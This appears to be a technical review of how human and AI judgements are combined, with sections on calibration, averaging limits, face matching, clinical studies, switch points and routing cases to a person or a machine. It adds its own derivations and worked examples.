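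*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence the models state. Using it to adjust the stated confidence greatly reduced the calibration error. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies often don't give to users of their commercial models.

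Users of those models have to calibrate the stated figure themselves and recalibrate it whenever the model changes. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of all 15 models, 0.367, even though it belongs to the same generation as one of the two best. GPT-5's score varied between 0.117 and 0.141 depending on how long it was set to reason.

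## When the less accurate partner lowers accuracy

The methods in the last section weight each partner's judgement by past results. A simpler method, which needs no past results, is to put both judgements on the same scale and average them. Two people who share only their confidence do something similar, and together they are less accurate than the stronger person alone when the weaker one's sensitivity is below about 0.41 of the stronger one's. Pairs of a person and a machine also have a limit, but it isn't always the same.

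### Matching faces

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, looked for this limit using a face-matching task familiar to border officers and forensic examiners. Participants saw 84 pairs of photographs, each for 30 seconds, and rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the two faces belonged to the same person or to different people. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The 73 participants were 27 forensic face examiners, 32 students, and 14 people interested in face identification but not trained in it.

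The machine was a neural network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers. The distance between two lists, s, measures how different the faces are. Phillips and colleagues stretched these distances to cover the same range as the human ratings, h:

ŝ = (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

They then averaged ŝ with one person's rating for each pair of photographs and calculated the AUC of the averages. The benefit is this AUC minus the better partner's AUC. They also averaged the ratings of every pair of people, and repeated the whole analysis on a newer test with fewer photographs, more people and a different network.

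| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of photographs | 84 | 20 |
| People | 73 | 184 |
| Machine's AUC | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Correlation between accuracy gap and benefit, two people | −0.74 | −0.70 |
| Correlation between accuracy gap and benefit, person and machine | −0.90 | −0.85 |
| Gap in AUC up to which averaging helped | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Average AUC, everyone paired with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
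| Average AUC, only people within the gap paired with it | 0.969 | 0.975 |

In the first test, a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still help a machine with an AUC of 0.947. Most people with an AUC below 0.855 lowered accuracy when paired with the machine. Of the 73 pairs of person and machine, 18 did worse than the machine alone, and the worst pair had an AUC of 0.874.

The correlation of −0.90 is less informative than it looks. Most participants were less accurate than the machine, so the better partner's AUC in their pairs is always the machine's 0.947. The correlation therefore mainly shows that averaging with a more accurate person gives a more accurate result, as one would expect. The 18 pairs that lost accuracy are better evidence of a limit.

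Phillips and colleagues suggest using the limit to choose partners. Their "intelligent fusion" combines a person's ratings with the machine's only if the person's AUC is within 0.092 of the machine's, and otherwise uses the machine alone. This raised the average AUC from 0.962 to 0.969, and no result was below the machine's 0.947.

Phillips and colleagues found the 0.092 limit by trying different limits on the same data and keeping the one with the highest average. Pairing everyone with the machine is the same as setting a very high limit, so the best limit couldn't have done worse than that on these data. The significance test comparing the two (p = 0.007) therefore proves little. A fair test would set the limit on one group of photographs and apply it to another. They could have used the second test for this, but they fitted a new limit to it, which was twice as high.

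It's also hard to tell who is within the limit. An AUC of 0.855 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 84 pairs of photographs, and an AUC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.11 with the 20 pairs of the second test (own calculations). Somebody who seems to be just within the limit could easily be well outside it.

### Doctors

In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues found a similar limit in pairs and larger groups of doctors. They used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, made separately by more than 140 doctors. They combined these by taking either the most confident doctor's answer or the majority's, as the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes. Under both rules, a group beat its best member only if its members were similarly accurate. This held for groups of different sizes and for best members of different ability.

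*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same with X-rays of the lower spine. It recommends combining readers' ratings when nobody knows how accurate each reader is, because groups do better than their average member. Someone who does know can follow the best reader when the others are much worse. A machine's accuracy is more often known, since its developers usually test it before anyone relies on it.

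### Where the limit comes from

Suppose we standardise both scores so that each has a noise of 1. Their sensitivities are d₁ and d₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. When we add the scores, the distance between the two kinds of case is d₁ + d₂ and the variance of the noise is 1 + 1 + 2ρ. The sensitivity of the sum, and so of the average, is

d′ = (d₁ + d₂)/√(2(1 + ρ))

With ρ at zero this is the WCS formula, with d′ in place of slopes. As in WCS, the weaker partner's noise counts as much as the stronger partner's. If r is again the ratio of the lower sensitivity to the higher, the average beats the better partner only when

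r > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

This limit is 0.41 for independent errors, 0.55 for a correlation of 0.2 and 0.67 for a correlation of 0.4 (own derivation and calculations).

We can use this to roughly estimate how correlated the errors were in the face tests. AUCs of 0.947 and 0.855 correspond to d′ values of about 2.29 and 1.50, a ratio of 0.65. For the limit to be at that ratio, the correlation would have to be about 0.37. That is plausible, because Steyvers and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.4 between people and image networks. But the limit in the second test corresponds to a ratio of 0.43, which implies a correlation of only 0.02. These estimates are our own calculations, and they assume that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread and the same correlation for both kinds of case.

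They also assume standardised scores, which Phillips and colleagues didn't use. Their formula matches the range of the machine's scores to that of the ratings, so one unusually large distance can squeeze all the other scores together. People can use 1 and 5 as often as they like, while only a few of the machine's scores will be near the ends of the scale. If a person's ratings vary k times as much as the machine's scores, the average breaks even when

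ρ = r − k(1 − r²)/2

The ratings of someone who used all five equally often would vary about twice as much as the machine's. With k at 2, a correlation of only 0.08 would give a limit of 0.65 (own derivation and calculations). The limit in the first test could therefore reflect shared errors, or just a scale that gave people too much weight.

A limit measured as a gap in AUC will also change as machines improve. If averaging still breaks even at a ratio of 0.65, the permitted gap shrinks from 0.092 for a machine with an AUC of 0.947 to 0.054 for one with an AUC of 0.99 (own calculation).

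### Fitting the weights

Phillips and colleagues advise combining two judgements only when the partners are similarly accurate. This is sound advice for plain averages, but with better weights, even a much less accurate partner can improve accuracy.

For the person at the edge of the limit in the first test, if the correlation really is 0.37, a plain average has an AUC of 0.947, the same as the machine alone. Giving the person's standardised rating 0.38 times the weight of the machine's score raises the AUC to 0.955. If the errors were independent, the best weights would give 0.973 (own calculations). "Intelligent fusion" is a crude version of this weighting, in which a person's rating gets either its usual weight or none.

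The best weights can't make a pair less accurate on average than its better member, because one option is to give the weaker partner no weight. They can still turn a right answer into a wrong one in a particular case, and they are only best for cases like those used to find them.

Weights estimated from a small sample have no such protection. Suppose a linear formula learns its weights from n labelled cases, half of each kind, and the best possible weights would give the pair a sensitivity of D. Errors in the estimated weights reduce the pair's sensitivity by roughly

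(4 + D²)/(2nD)

Adding the partner helps only if this loss is smaller than the gain, D − d₁. Here are the results for a machine with a d′ of 3, which is right 93% of the time, and a person with a d′ of 1, who is right 69% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | d′ with the best weights | Labelled cases needed before the person helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | about 15 |
| 0.2 | 3.03 | about 80 |
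| 0.3 | 3.002 | about 1,200 |

The derivation and figures are this report's own, and the approximation is poor for very small samples. When a person can improve on the machine only slightly, it takes more data to include their judgement without lowering accuracy. With only 50 labelled cases and a machine this good, it is probably best to leave the person's weight at zero, unless there is reason to think that the two make nearly independent errors.

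### Why calibration gives no guarantee

Suppose both partners are perfectly calibrated, but nobody has any records of them together. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any rule for combining their probabilities, other than always following the same partner, will in some cases be less accurate than the less accurate partner.

Their theorem covers questions with two possible answers. A rule takes each partner's calibrated probability and returns one answer, with no element of chance. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate partner in every possible situation, which is a very low standard. The theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same partner, except possibly when another partner is completely certain. (There is also a technical exception for when the chosen partner is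 at exactly 50%.)

The example below adapts the construction in the proof to Qodrat and the camera to show how this can happen. The numbers are this report's own, and each percentage is the stated probability of "over".

| Deliveries | Qodrat | Camera | Where the foot was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 80% | 30% | Behind |
| 28 | 80% | 100% | Over |
| 3 | 100% | 30% | Over |

Both are calibrated. Qodrat gives 80% on 35 deliveries, and the foot was over on 28 of them. The camera gives 30% on 10 deliveries, and the foot was over on 3. If we add another 38 deliveries with the two columns of percentages swapped, Qodrat alone and the camera alone each make 10 mistakes over all 76.

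If the pair follows the more confident partner, it makes 14 mistakes. It is wrong on every delivery for which one partner gives 80% and the other 30%. Averaging the two probabilities or adding their log odds also produces 14 mistakes. But anyone who had kept a record would know that the answer is always "behind" when the partners give 80% and 30%, and would make no mistakes.

From calibration, we know how often the foot is over when Qodrat gives 80%, but not how often it is over when Qodrat gives 80% and the camera gives 30%. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to work this out: knowing that the two judgements are independent, or learning from cases that both partners judged. The fitted weights above use the second.

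Peng and colleagues show that every rule that sometimes overrides a partner who isn't certain does worse than both partners in some situation, though that situation may be as contrived as the one in the table. The theorem is sometimes taken to show more than this. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites it as showing that a pair generally can't beat both its members with a rule based only on their overall accuracy, but the rules in the theorem use a probability for each case, and such rules often beat both members.

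The exception for certainty suggests a safe way to work together. One partner makes the decisions, and the other overrules them only when completely sure. If both are calibrated, this can't reduce accuracy. A confidence of 95% isn't enough, because the partner's accuracy may be well below 95% on the deliveries where the other disagrees. But certainty is hard to establish. Even if the camera were right on all 300 test deliveries for which it output 100%, its true error rate on such deliveries could be as high as 1% (own calculation).

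The theorem also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, as in the Brier score, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst partner. In the example, averaging does much better, with a Brier score of 0.073 compared with 0.101 for each partner alone (own calculation), even though it makes four more mistakes than either. Averaging is therefore less risky for someone who wants a good probability than for someone who needs a yes or no answer.

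### As machines improve

In the next table, the machine's accuracy rises while the person's stays at 75%. The two kinds of case are equally common, and all figures were calculated for this report.

| Machine alone | Plain average, independent errors | Best weights, independent errors | Plain average, correlation 0.3 | Best weights, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
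| 85% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 86.5% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 96.9% | 99.0% |

A plain average becomes steadily more harmful as the machine becomes more accurate. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, averaging increases the number of mistakes by about 70% if the two partners' errors are independent, and triples the number if the errors have a correlation of 0.3.

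With the best weights and independent errors, the person prevents 32% of the mistakes of an equally accurate machine and still prevents 23% of the mistakes of a machine that is right 99% of the time, though that machine makes far fewer mistakes to begin with. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.3, most of the benefit remains for the first machine in the table, but none remains for the last. As the gap in accuracy grows, whether a person can help depends less on how accurate they are and more on whether they make different mistakes from the machine.

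In medicine, the gap in accuracy between a person and a machine can now be very wide. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

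These are open questions with many possible diagnoses, so the formulas for two answers don't apply. But we can work out what the physicians could add if they and the system succeeded or failed independently. On the hard cases, a physician would be right and the system wrong 6% of the time, and the reverse would happen 53% of the time. A pair that always recognised the right diagnosis when either of them had it would reach 89% accuracy, but when only one of them was right, the system would be the one nine times out of ten (own calculations).

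Campagner and colleagues study such a pair when it chooses between two answers and keeps any answer both members agree on. They prove that the pair beats both members only if it is right more often than wrong when it follows the person against the machine, and also when it follows the machine against the person. A physician who overruled Microsoft's system in every disagreement would fall far short of this condition, because the physician is right in only a few of them. To beat the system, the pair would have to identify those few.

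The gap may be narrower in a real hospital. TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, according to a Korean news story by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. But a specialist who is right more often may still make the same mistakes as the system.

### Do people still know something the machine doesn't?

Experiments with people and machines suggest that the result depends on which partner is more accurate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* reports a meta-analysis in which combinations gained 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better than the AI. When the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. People may still have had something to add in those cases, because losses can also occur when people have useful information but combine it badly.

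People's independent answers in the cases the machine gets wrong are more informative. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) collected ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong and the person had independently given the right answer. People were therefore right on about 57% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 73% of the cases it got right (own calculations). They had some knowledge the AI lacked, but they were also more likely to be wrong when it was wrong.

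A second person who judged the same cases alone wasn't a very good check. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person agreed with the first only 47% of the time.

Campagner and colleagues provide similar counts for seven clinical studies in which doctors answered before seeing the AI's output. The experimenters simulated the AI in five of them, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. The other two used real AI and gave very different results.

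| | Spinal X-rays | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' accuracy alone | 79% | 77% |
| AI's accuracy | 78% | 73% |
| Doctors right when the AI was right (own calculation) | 79% | 86% |
| Doctors right when the AI was wrong (own calculation) | 78% | 52% |

With the X-rays, the doctors were as accurate on the cases the AI got wrong as on the rest, as would be expected if their errors were independent of the AI's. With the endoscopy videos, they did little better than chance when the AI was wrong. The X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so its result may be partly luck.

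None of these studies has a gap nearly as wide as the one in Microsoft's. The closest comparison is probably the contest to predict crowdfunding results, where no combination of people and models beat the best model alone. The most important figure for Microsoft's system is how often physicians are right on the 17% of hard cases it gets wrong, and nobody seems to have published it.

That figure would probably be higher if physicians had information the machine lacked. Neither side could learn anything beyond what the simulated cases contained. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a person with extra information can beat even the best possible prediction from the machine's data. Further training on those data wouldn't remove this advantage, but giving the machine the same information could.

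*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* measures an AI's usefulness by its marginal value, which is how much it improves decisions for someone who already has the human's information. An AI can become more accurate without gaining marginal value if it only gets better at what the person already knew. The same measure works for a person who joins a machine, and it explains why the accuracy gap is only a rough guide to a partner's usefulness.

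One of the paper's cases is a disease so rare that neither the doctor nor the AI can ever be sure enough alone to start treatment. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has it, and doctors treat only when the probability is above 50%. A positive result from the AI has a likelihood ratio of 100, and a positive judgement from the doctor has one of 20. The AI's result alone raises the probability to 9%, and the doctor's judgement alone raises it to 2%. If the two are independent and both positive, the probability is 67% (own calculation), which is high enough to treat. The doctor's evidence is much weaker than the AI's, but doctors would treat no patients without it.

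Negatively correlated errors would be better still. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that if the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from the person, the person can use its predictions to guarantee better decisions, even without knowing exactly how good the AI's information is. Plain averaging also becomes safer. With a correlation of −0.2, the weaker partner needs only 0.26 of the stronger one's sensitivity for the average to match the stronger partner alone, instead of 0.41 when errors are uncorrelated (own calculation).

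## Letting the person see the score, or sending each case to one of the two

In the most common arrangement, no formula combines the two judgements. The camera's 0.7 appears on a screen, and Qodrat decides for himself.

Showing Qodrat the camera's score on a screen differs somewhat from adding a second umpire. Jalal forms his own opinion, but if Qodrat sees the 0.7 before he makes up his mind, his answer will already reflect it. Suppose "over" and "behind" are equally likely, and Qodrat alone would be 60% sure of "over". After combining this with the camera's independent 70%, he should be 78% sure. If an official in the stand then treats Qodrat's 78% as a separate opinion and combines it with the camera's 70%, the result is 89%, because the official has counted the camera twice (own calculations).

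Qodrat also has to work out how far to trust the camera, which doesn't adjust its confidence scale to his.

### Confidence that drifts towards the machine's

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *As Confidence Aligns* whether people match a machine's confidence the way they match a human partner's. They asked 270 people to guess from facts such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. In the round with the AI, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right on 64% without its help.

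Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's in the middle round, by 0.42 standard deviations, and was still 0.30 closer in the last round, without the AI. Telling people after each question whether they were right weakened the effect. It made no significant difference whether the AI gave advice, competed with the participant under a rule that the more confident answer counts, or made the decisions while the participant watched.

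This drift made most people's calibration worse. About three quarters of the participants were overconfident in the middle round but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% took their confidence further from their accuracy. In the first round, the more accurate participants had been slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). That link was no longer detectable in the later rounds, so a person's average confidence was almost no guide to their accuracy. When the more confident answer counted as the joint decision, pairs with a badly calibrated person were also less accurate.

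However, everyone in the study had the same AI, and nobody did all three rounds without one, so some of the drift in confidence may have had other causes. People who start out unusually confident or unconfident often drift towards the middle when measured again, and some may have grown surer with practice. Friedemann and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same people a bold partner and a timid one. The same comparison with two AIs would show how much of the drift comes from the AI.

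When the AI gave advice, people's confidence in their final answers averaged within 3.0 points of the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. This may be reasonable, since someone who adopts the AI's answer has good reason to adopt its confidence too.

### When to switch

A person who has to choose between their own answer and a machine's should take the machine's when it is more likely to be right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) turn this into a rule with a switch point, the machine confidence at which both answers are equally likely to be right. The person keeps their own answer when the machine's confidence is below that point and switches when it is above.

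Suppose the person is always right with probability c, and the machine with probability θ. Let d be the distance between the machine's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, measured in log odds and divided by the spread. The accuracy of someone who uses the best switch point is then

c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

where

r = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))]/d − d/2

The part with c covers the cases the person answers because the machine's confidence is too low. The rest covers the machine's right answers above the switch point. The formula includes metacognitive sensitivity, as d, but not calibration, because a person who knows where the switch point lies doesn't need the machine's percentages to be accurate.

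Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who each completed 100 trials. In each trial, participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and picked the most common colour, which had 150 dots while three others had 100 each. They rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their minds before learning the right answer. Each participant worked with one of five AIs. The table gives each AI's metacognitive sensitivity as an AUC, and its last column applies the formula to a person who is always 55% likely to be right (own calculation).

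| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Best switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The AI in the bottom row was no more accurate than the people it advised, yet it raised their accuracy to 78%. An AI that was more accurate but had an AUC of 0.89 raised it only to 73%. People used the confidence figures well, coming within about four points of the formula in every group.

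They had favourable conditions, since the feedback let them learn what each AI's confidence meant. An AUC of 0.99 is also extremely high, while the people in Friedemann's experiments reached about 0.66 when judging their own answers.

It is also sometimes better to reject both answers than to choose between them. When the 55% AI had low confidence, its colour was almost certainly wrong, so anyone who had picked the same colour should have changed it, a change the switch-point rule never produces. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, changing these answers would have added about two percentage points to accuracy (own calculation).

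### Advice that people don't take

People used an AI's confidence much less well when the task was to catch liars. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people read ten short statements, half of them deceptive, about events such as surgery or a car accident. Each statement came with a prediction from a fictitious AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and participants knew which. The AI's prediction was shown on a slider from "lie" to "truth", closer to an end when the AI was more confident. Participants gave their own judgements on a slider too.

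People set their slider an average of 19 points out of 100 closer to "truth" than the AI's score when the AI predicted a lie, and 5 points closer to "lie" when it predicted the truth. They also departed further from the AI's confident predictions than from its less confident ones.

Arithmetic explains part of that finding. Someone who always moved the slider half as far from the middle as the AI did would differ from it by 2 or 3 points when the AI was 5 points from the middle, and by more than 20 when it was 45 points away, even though they treated confident predictions no differently. But this would happen equally with both kinds of prediction, whereas the size of people's departures grew with confidence only when the AI predicted a lie. People do seem reluctant to accept a confident accusation, perhaps because calling an honest person a liar has social consequences.

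With the 89% AI, people's ratings separated lies from truths with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI's scores. People must have ranked the statements differently from the AI for the AUC to fall. Some of the loss may come from the analysis, which pooled ratings from people who used the slider differently. With the 54% AI, people did about as badly as the AI.

Loconte and colleagues also asked participants who was better at the task, on a scale from 1 (the AI) to 10 (themselves). Those with the 89% AI gave an average of 5.95, slightly in their own favour. Most studies find that people detect lies at about chance level. Telling people how reliable a machine is evidently doesn't help much if they don't know how poorly they do the task themselves.

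Professionals make a similar mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions, contextual information about the patient that the AI didn't have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions, on average, did not. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that the experiment had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays.

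Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two errors by radiologists, who gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came largely from the same image. The next table, calculated for this report, shows how these errors interact when the radiologist and the AI are equally good, their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, and half of all patients have the disease.

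| | Both 80% sure of disease | Radiologist 80% sure of disease, AI 90% sure of none |
|---|---|---|
| Correct combination | 86% for disease | 63% for no disease |
| Ignoring the correlation | 94% for disease | 69% for no disease |
| Also giving the AI half its weight | 89% for disease | 57% for disease |

When the radiologist and the AI agree, the errors partly cancel, and the radiologist ends up only a little too confident. When they disagree, giving the AI too little weight leads to the wrong diagnosis. A hospital that checked only whether its radiologists' confidence was about right could miss this problem, because the two agree on most cases.

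*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* studies an AI already used to find pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). It reports that radiologists actively judge the AI's output instead of accepting or rejecting all of it, and that there are lasting differences between individuals. The AI's average effect can therefore be zero even when some radiologists do better with it and others do worse.

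*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on such arrangements. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This meta-analysis is also the source of the last section's finding that combinations gain when the human is better and lose when the AI is. MIT Sloan adds that combinations looked more promising for creating content. All the experiments in this section so far appeared after the meta-analysis's search ended, and they mostly fit the pattern. The exception is the dot experiment, where people beat an AI that was 66% accurate and better than they were alone, as long as its confidence was informative.

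### Counting corrections

An average gain or loss doesn't show where a person went wrong. Campagner and colleagues sort cases into eight patterns, by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. Counting the cases in each pattern shows whether the final decisions meet the last section's condition for beating both partners. They must correct each partner's errors more often than they overturn that partner's right answers.

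Suppose that, over 100 deliveries, Qodrat's first judgement is right on 75 and the camera's answer is right on 80. He then sees the camera's answer and makes a final decision, either following it fairly readily or mostly keeping to his own view.

| First answers | Deliveries | Right in the end, if he follows readily | Right in the end, if he is stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 62 | 62 |
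| Only Qodrat right | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| Only the camera right | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 79 |

If Qodrat follows the camera readily, he corrects nine of its errors and overturns six of its right answers, so he ends up with three more right answers than the camera. If he is stubborn, he corrects 11 errors but overturns 12 right answers, and ends up with one fewer. Both results beat the 75 he gets on his own, so both would look like successes if he were compared only with his unaided score.

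This count assumes that Qodrat never changes an answer on which he and the camera agree. If he sometimes does, abandoning a wrong answer counts in his favour and abandoning a right one counts against him.

Campagner and colleagues applied the count to the seven clinical studies mentioned in the last section, in which doctors made a final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The first three percentage columns come from the paper. The last three cover cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, and are this report's calculations from the paper's counts.

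| Study | Doctors alone | AI | Doctors after advice | Doctor kept own answer | Right when keeping it | Right when switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% | 69% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% | 75% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% | 55% |
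| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% | 60% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% | 88% |

Doctors improved on their own first answers in all seven studies. Their final answers were also more accurate than the AI's in only three studies, the same three in which the AI was less accurate than the doctors' first answers.

In the other four studies, the doctors overruled the AI too often. They kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and when they did, they were wrong more often than right. This agrees with the finding that radiologists give an AI too little weight. Campagner and colleagues call these four cases a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but the counts don't support that explanation, and "stubbornness" might be a better name. None of the seven studies shows that doctors did worse than an AI because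 they deferred to it too readily.

The successes also need careful interpretation. In the ulcerative colitis study, doctors had 70 more right answers at the end than at first, out of 4,336. More than half of that gain came from cases where the AI had agreed with the doctor's first answer (own calculation). The doctors can't have got those corrections from the AI's verdict, so they may simply have thought again. A group that answered twice without any AI, like the one Kawachi and Kawachi used, would show how much a second look helps.

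### Sending each case to one judge

If people overrule a machine at the wrong moments, one remedy is to take that choice away from them. A rule assigns each case to either the person or the machine, and whichever one gets the case gives the final answer. Computer scientists call this learning to defer.

Nalisnick and colleagues set out the best possible rule, which Mozannar and Sontag derived. For a machine that makes full use of the case's visible features, x, the rule sends the case to the person if

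P(person is right | x) > max P(y | x)

The right-hand side is the machine's probability for its most probable answer y, so the case goes to the person or the machine, whichever is more likely to be right on similar cases. A person who is less accurate than the machine overall can still receive the cases on which they do better.

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) consider an organisation that has only a fixed number of human reviews. If a machine gives a calibrated probability p and the reviewer never makes mistakes, each review prevents an error with a probability of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The organisation should therefore send the cases closest to 50%. Real reviewers make mistakes, which limits how many cases are worth sending. If a reviewer is right 75% of the time on every kind of case, only cases with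 p between 25% and 75% should go to them, however many reviews are available (own derivation).

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried such a rule at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether a sentence from an answer by Gemini, Google's language model, was factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched that answer.

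On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the several people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

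People had to rate only 15% of the sentences to produce the gain of 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the true gain is probably a little smaller. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

The experiment then tested whether the AI could help the people who received its hardest cases. Nine groups of raters got different kinds of help and a tenth got none. Accuracy improved significantly only when raters saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had judged wrongly, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, which is not a significant difference.

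Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching about 85%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. The AI's verdict was wrong on about four in ten of the sentences that the rule had picked because the AI was unsure. Showing raters the AI's confidence as well didn't solve the problem.

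When several people rated each sentence and could see the evidence, the human majority got 84.5% of the 280 sentences right, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues compare this with the earlier 89.3%, but practice may explain part of the difference, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again and raters without help were improving too. In a later round, unaided individuals reached 82.7% on the full set. By then, seeing the evidence no longer helped significantly, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy.

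So the best kind of help changed as people learned the task. It should also change as the AI improves, because people may then outperform it on fewer sentences.

### What the rule has to know

Routing by the AI's confidence works only if people do better where the AI is unsure. In general, the rule also has to predict how well the person will do. Nalisnick and colleagues prove how much it needs to know. Suppose the rule sorts cases into groups and has a calibrated estimate of the person's accuracy in each. It then makes the best possible choices if, and only if, the groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the machine is. (The theorem ignores ties.)

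This requires less information than a full model of the person, because the rule depends only on who is better, not by how much. But the more the person's advantage depends on fine details of each case, the finer the groups have to be. At the extreme, the rule would have to capture nearly everything that makes the person good at the task, and it could then be used to answer the cases without the person.

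It may also lack the information that matters. In the earlier example, Qodrat is right 95% of the time in good light and 55% in poor light, and the two are equally common. The camera works equally well in any light. Suppose its confidence is calibrated, and is 95% on half of the deliveries and 80% on the rest. Alone, the camera is then right 87.5% of the time.

A rule that uses both the light and the camera's score sends Qodrat the deliveries where the light is good and the camera's confidence is only 80%. These are a quarter of all deliveries, and sending them to him raises accuracy to 91%. A rule that uses only the camera's score has to rely on Qodrat's average accuracy of 75%. Because that is below 80%, the rule's best option is never to send him a delivery, even when the light is good (own calculations).

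Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss can remain however well engineers build the rule, if the person uses information that isn't available to the rule. Formulas that combine two answers don't have this problem, because the person's answer reflects that information. A practical compromise is to let the person hand cases back. If the rule sends Qodrat every delivery on which the camera's confidence is 80%, and he returns those in poor light, the pair gets the full 91%. But he has to attend to twice as many deliveries and know when he can't see well.

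### Routing or combining

Routing saves work but discards one of the two judgements. To see how much accuracy this loses, suppose Jalal works with a camera and each is right on 84% of deliveries. Their errors are independent, and the foot is always 2 cm from the line. The figures are this report's own calculations.

| Method | Deliveries Jalal judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | None | 84.1% |
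| Jalal decides when the camera is less than 84% sure | 40% | 90.3% |
| On the same deliveries, a formula combines both | 40% | 91.2% |
| A formula combines both every time | 100% | 92.1% |

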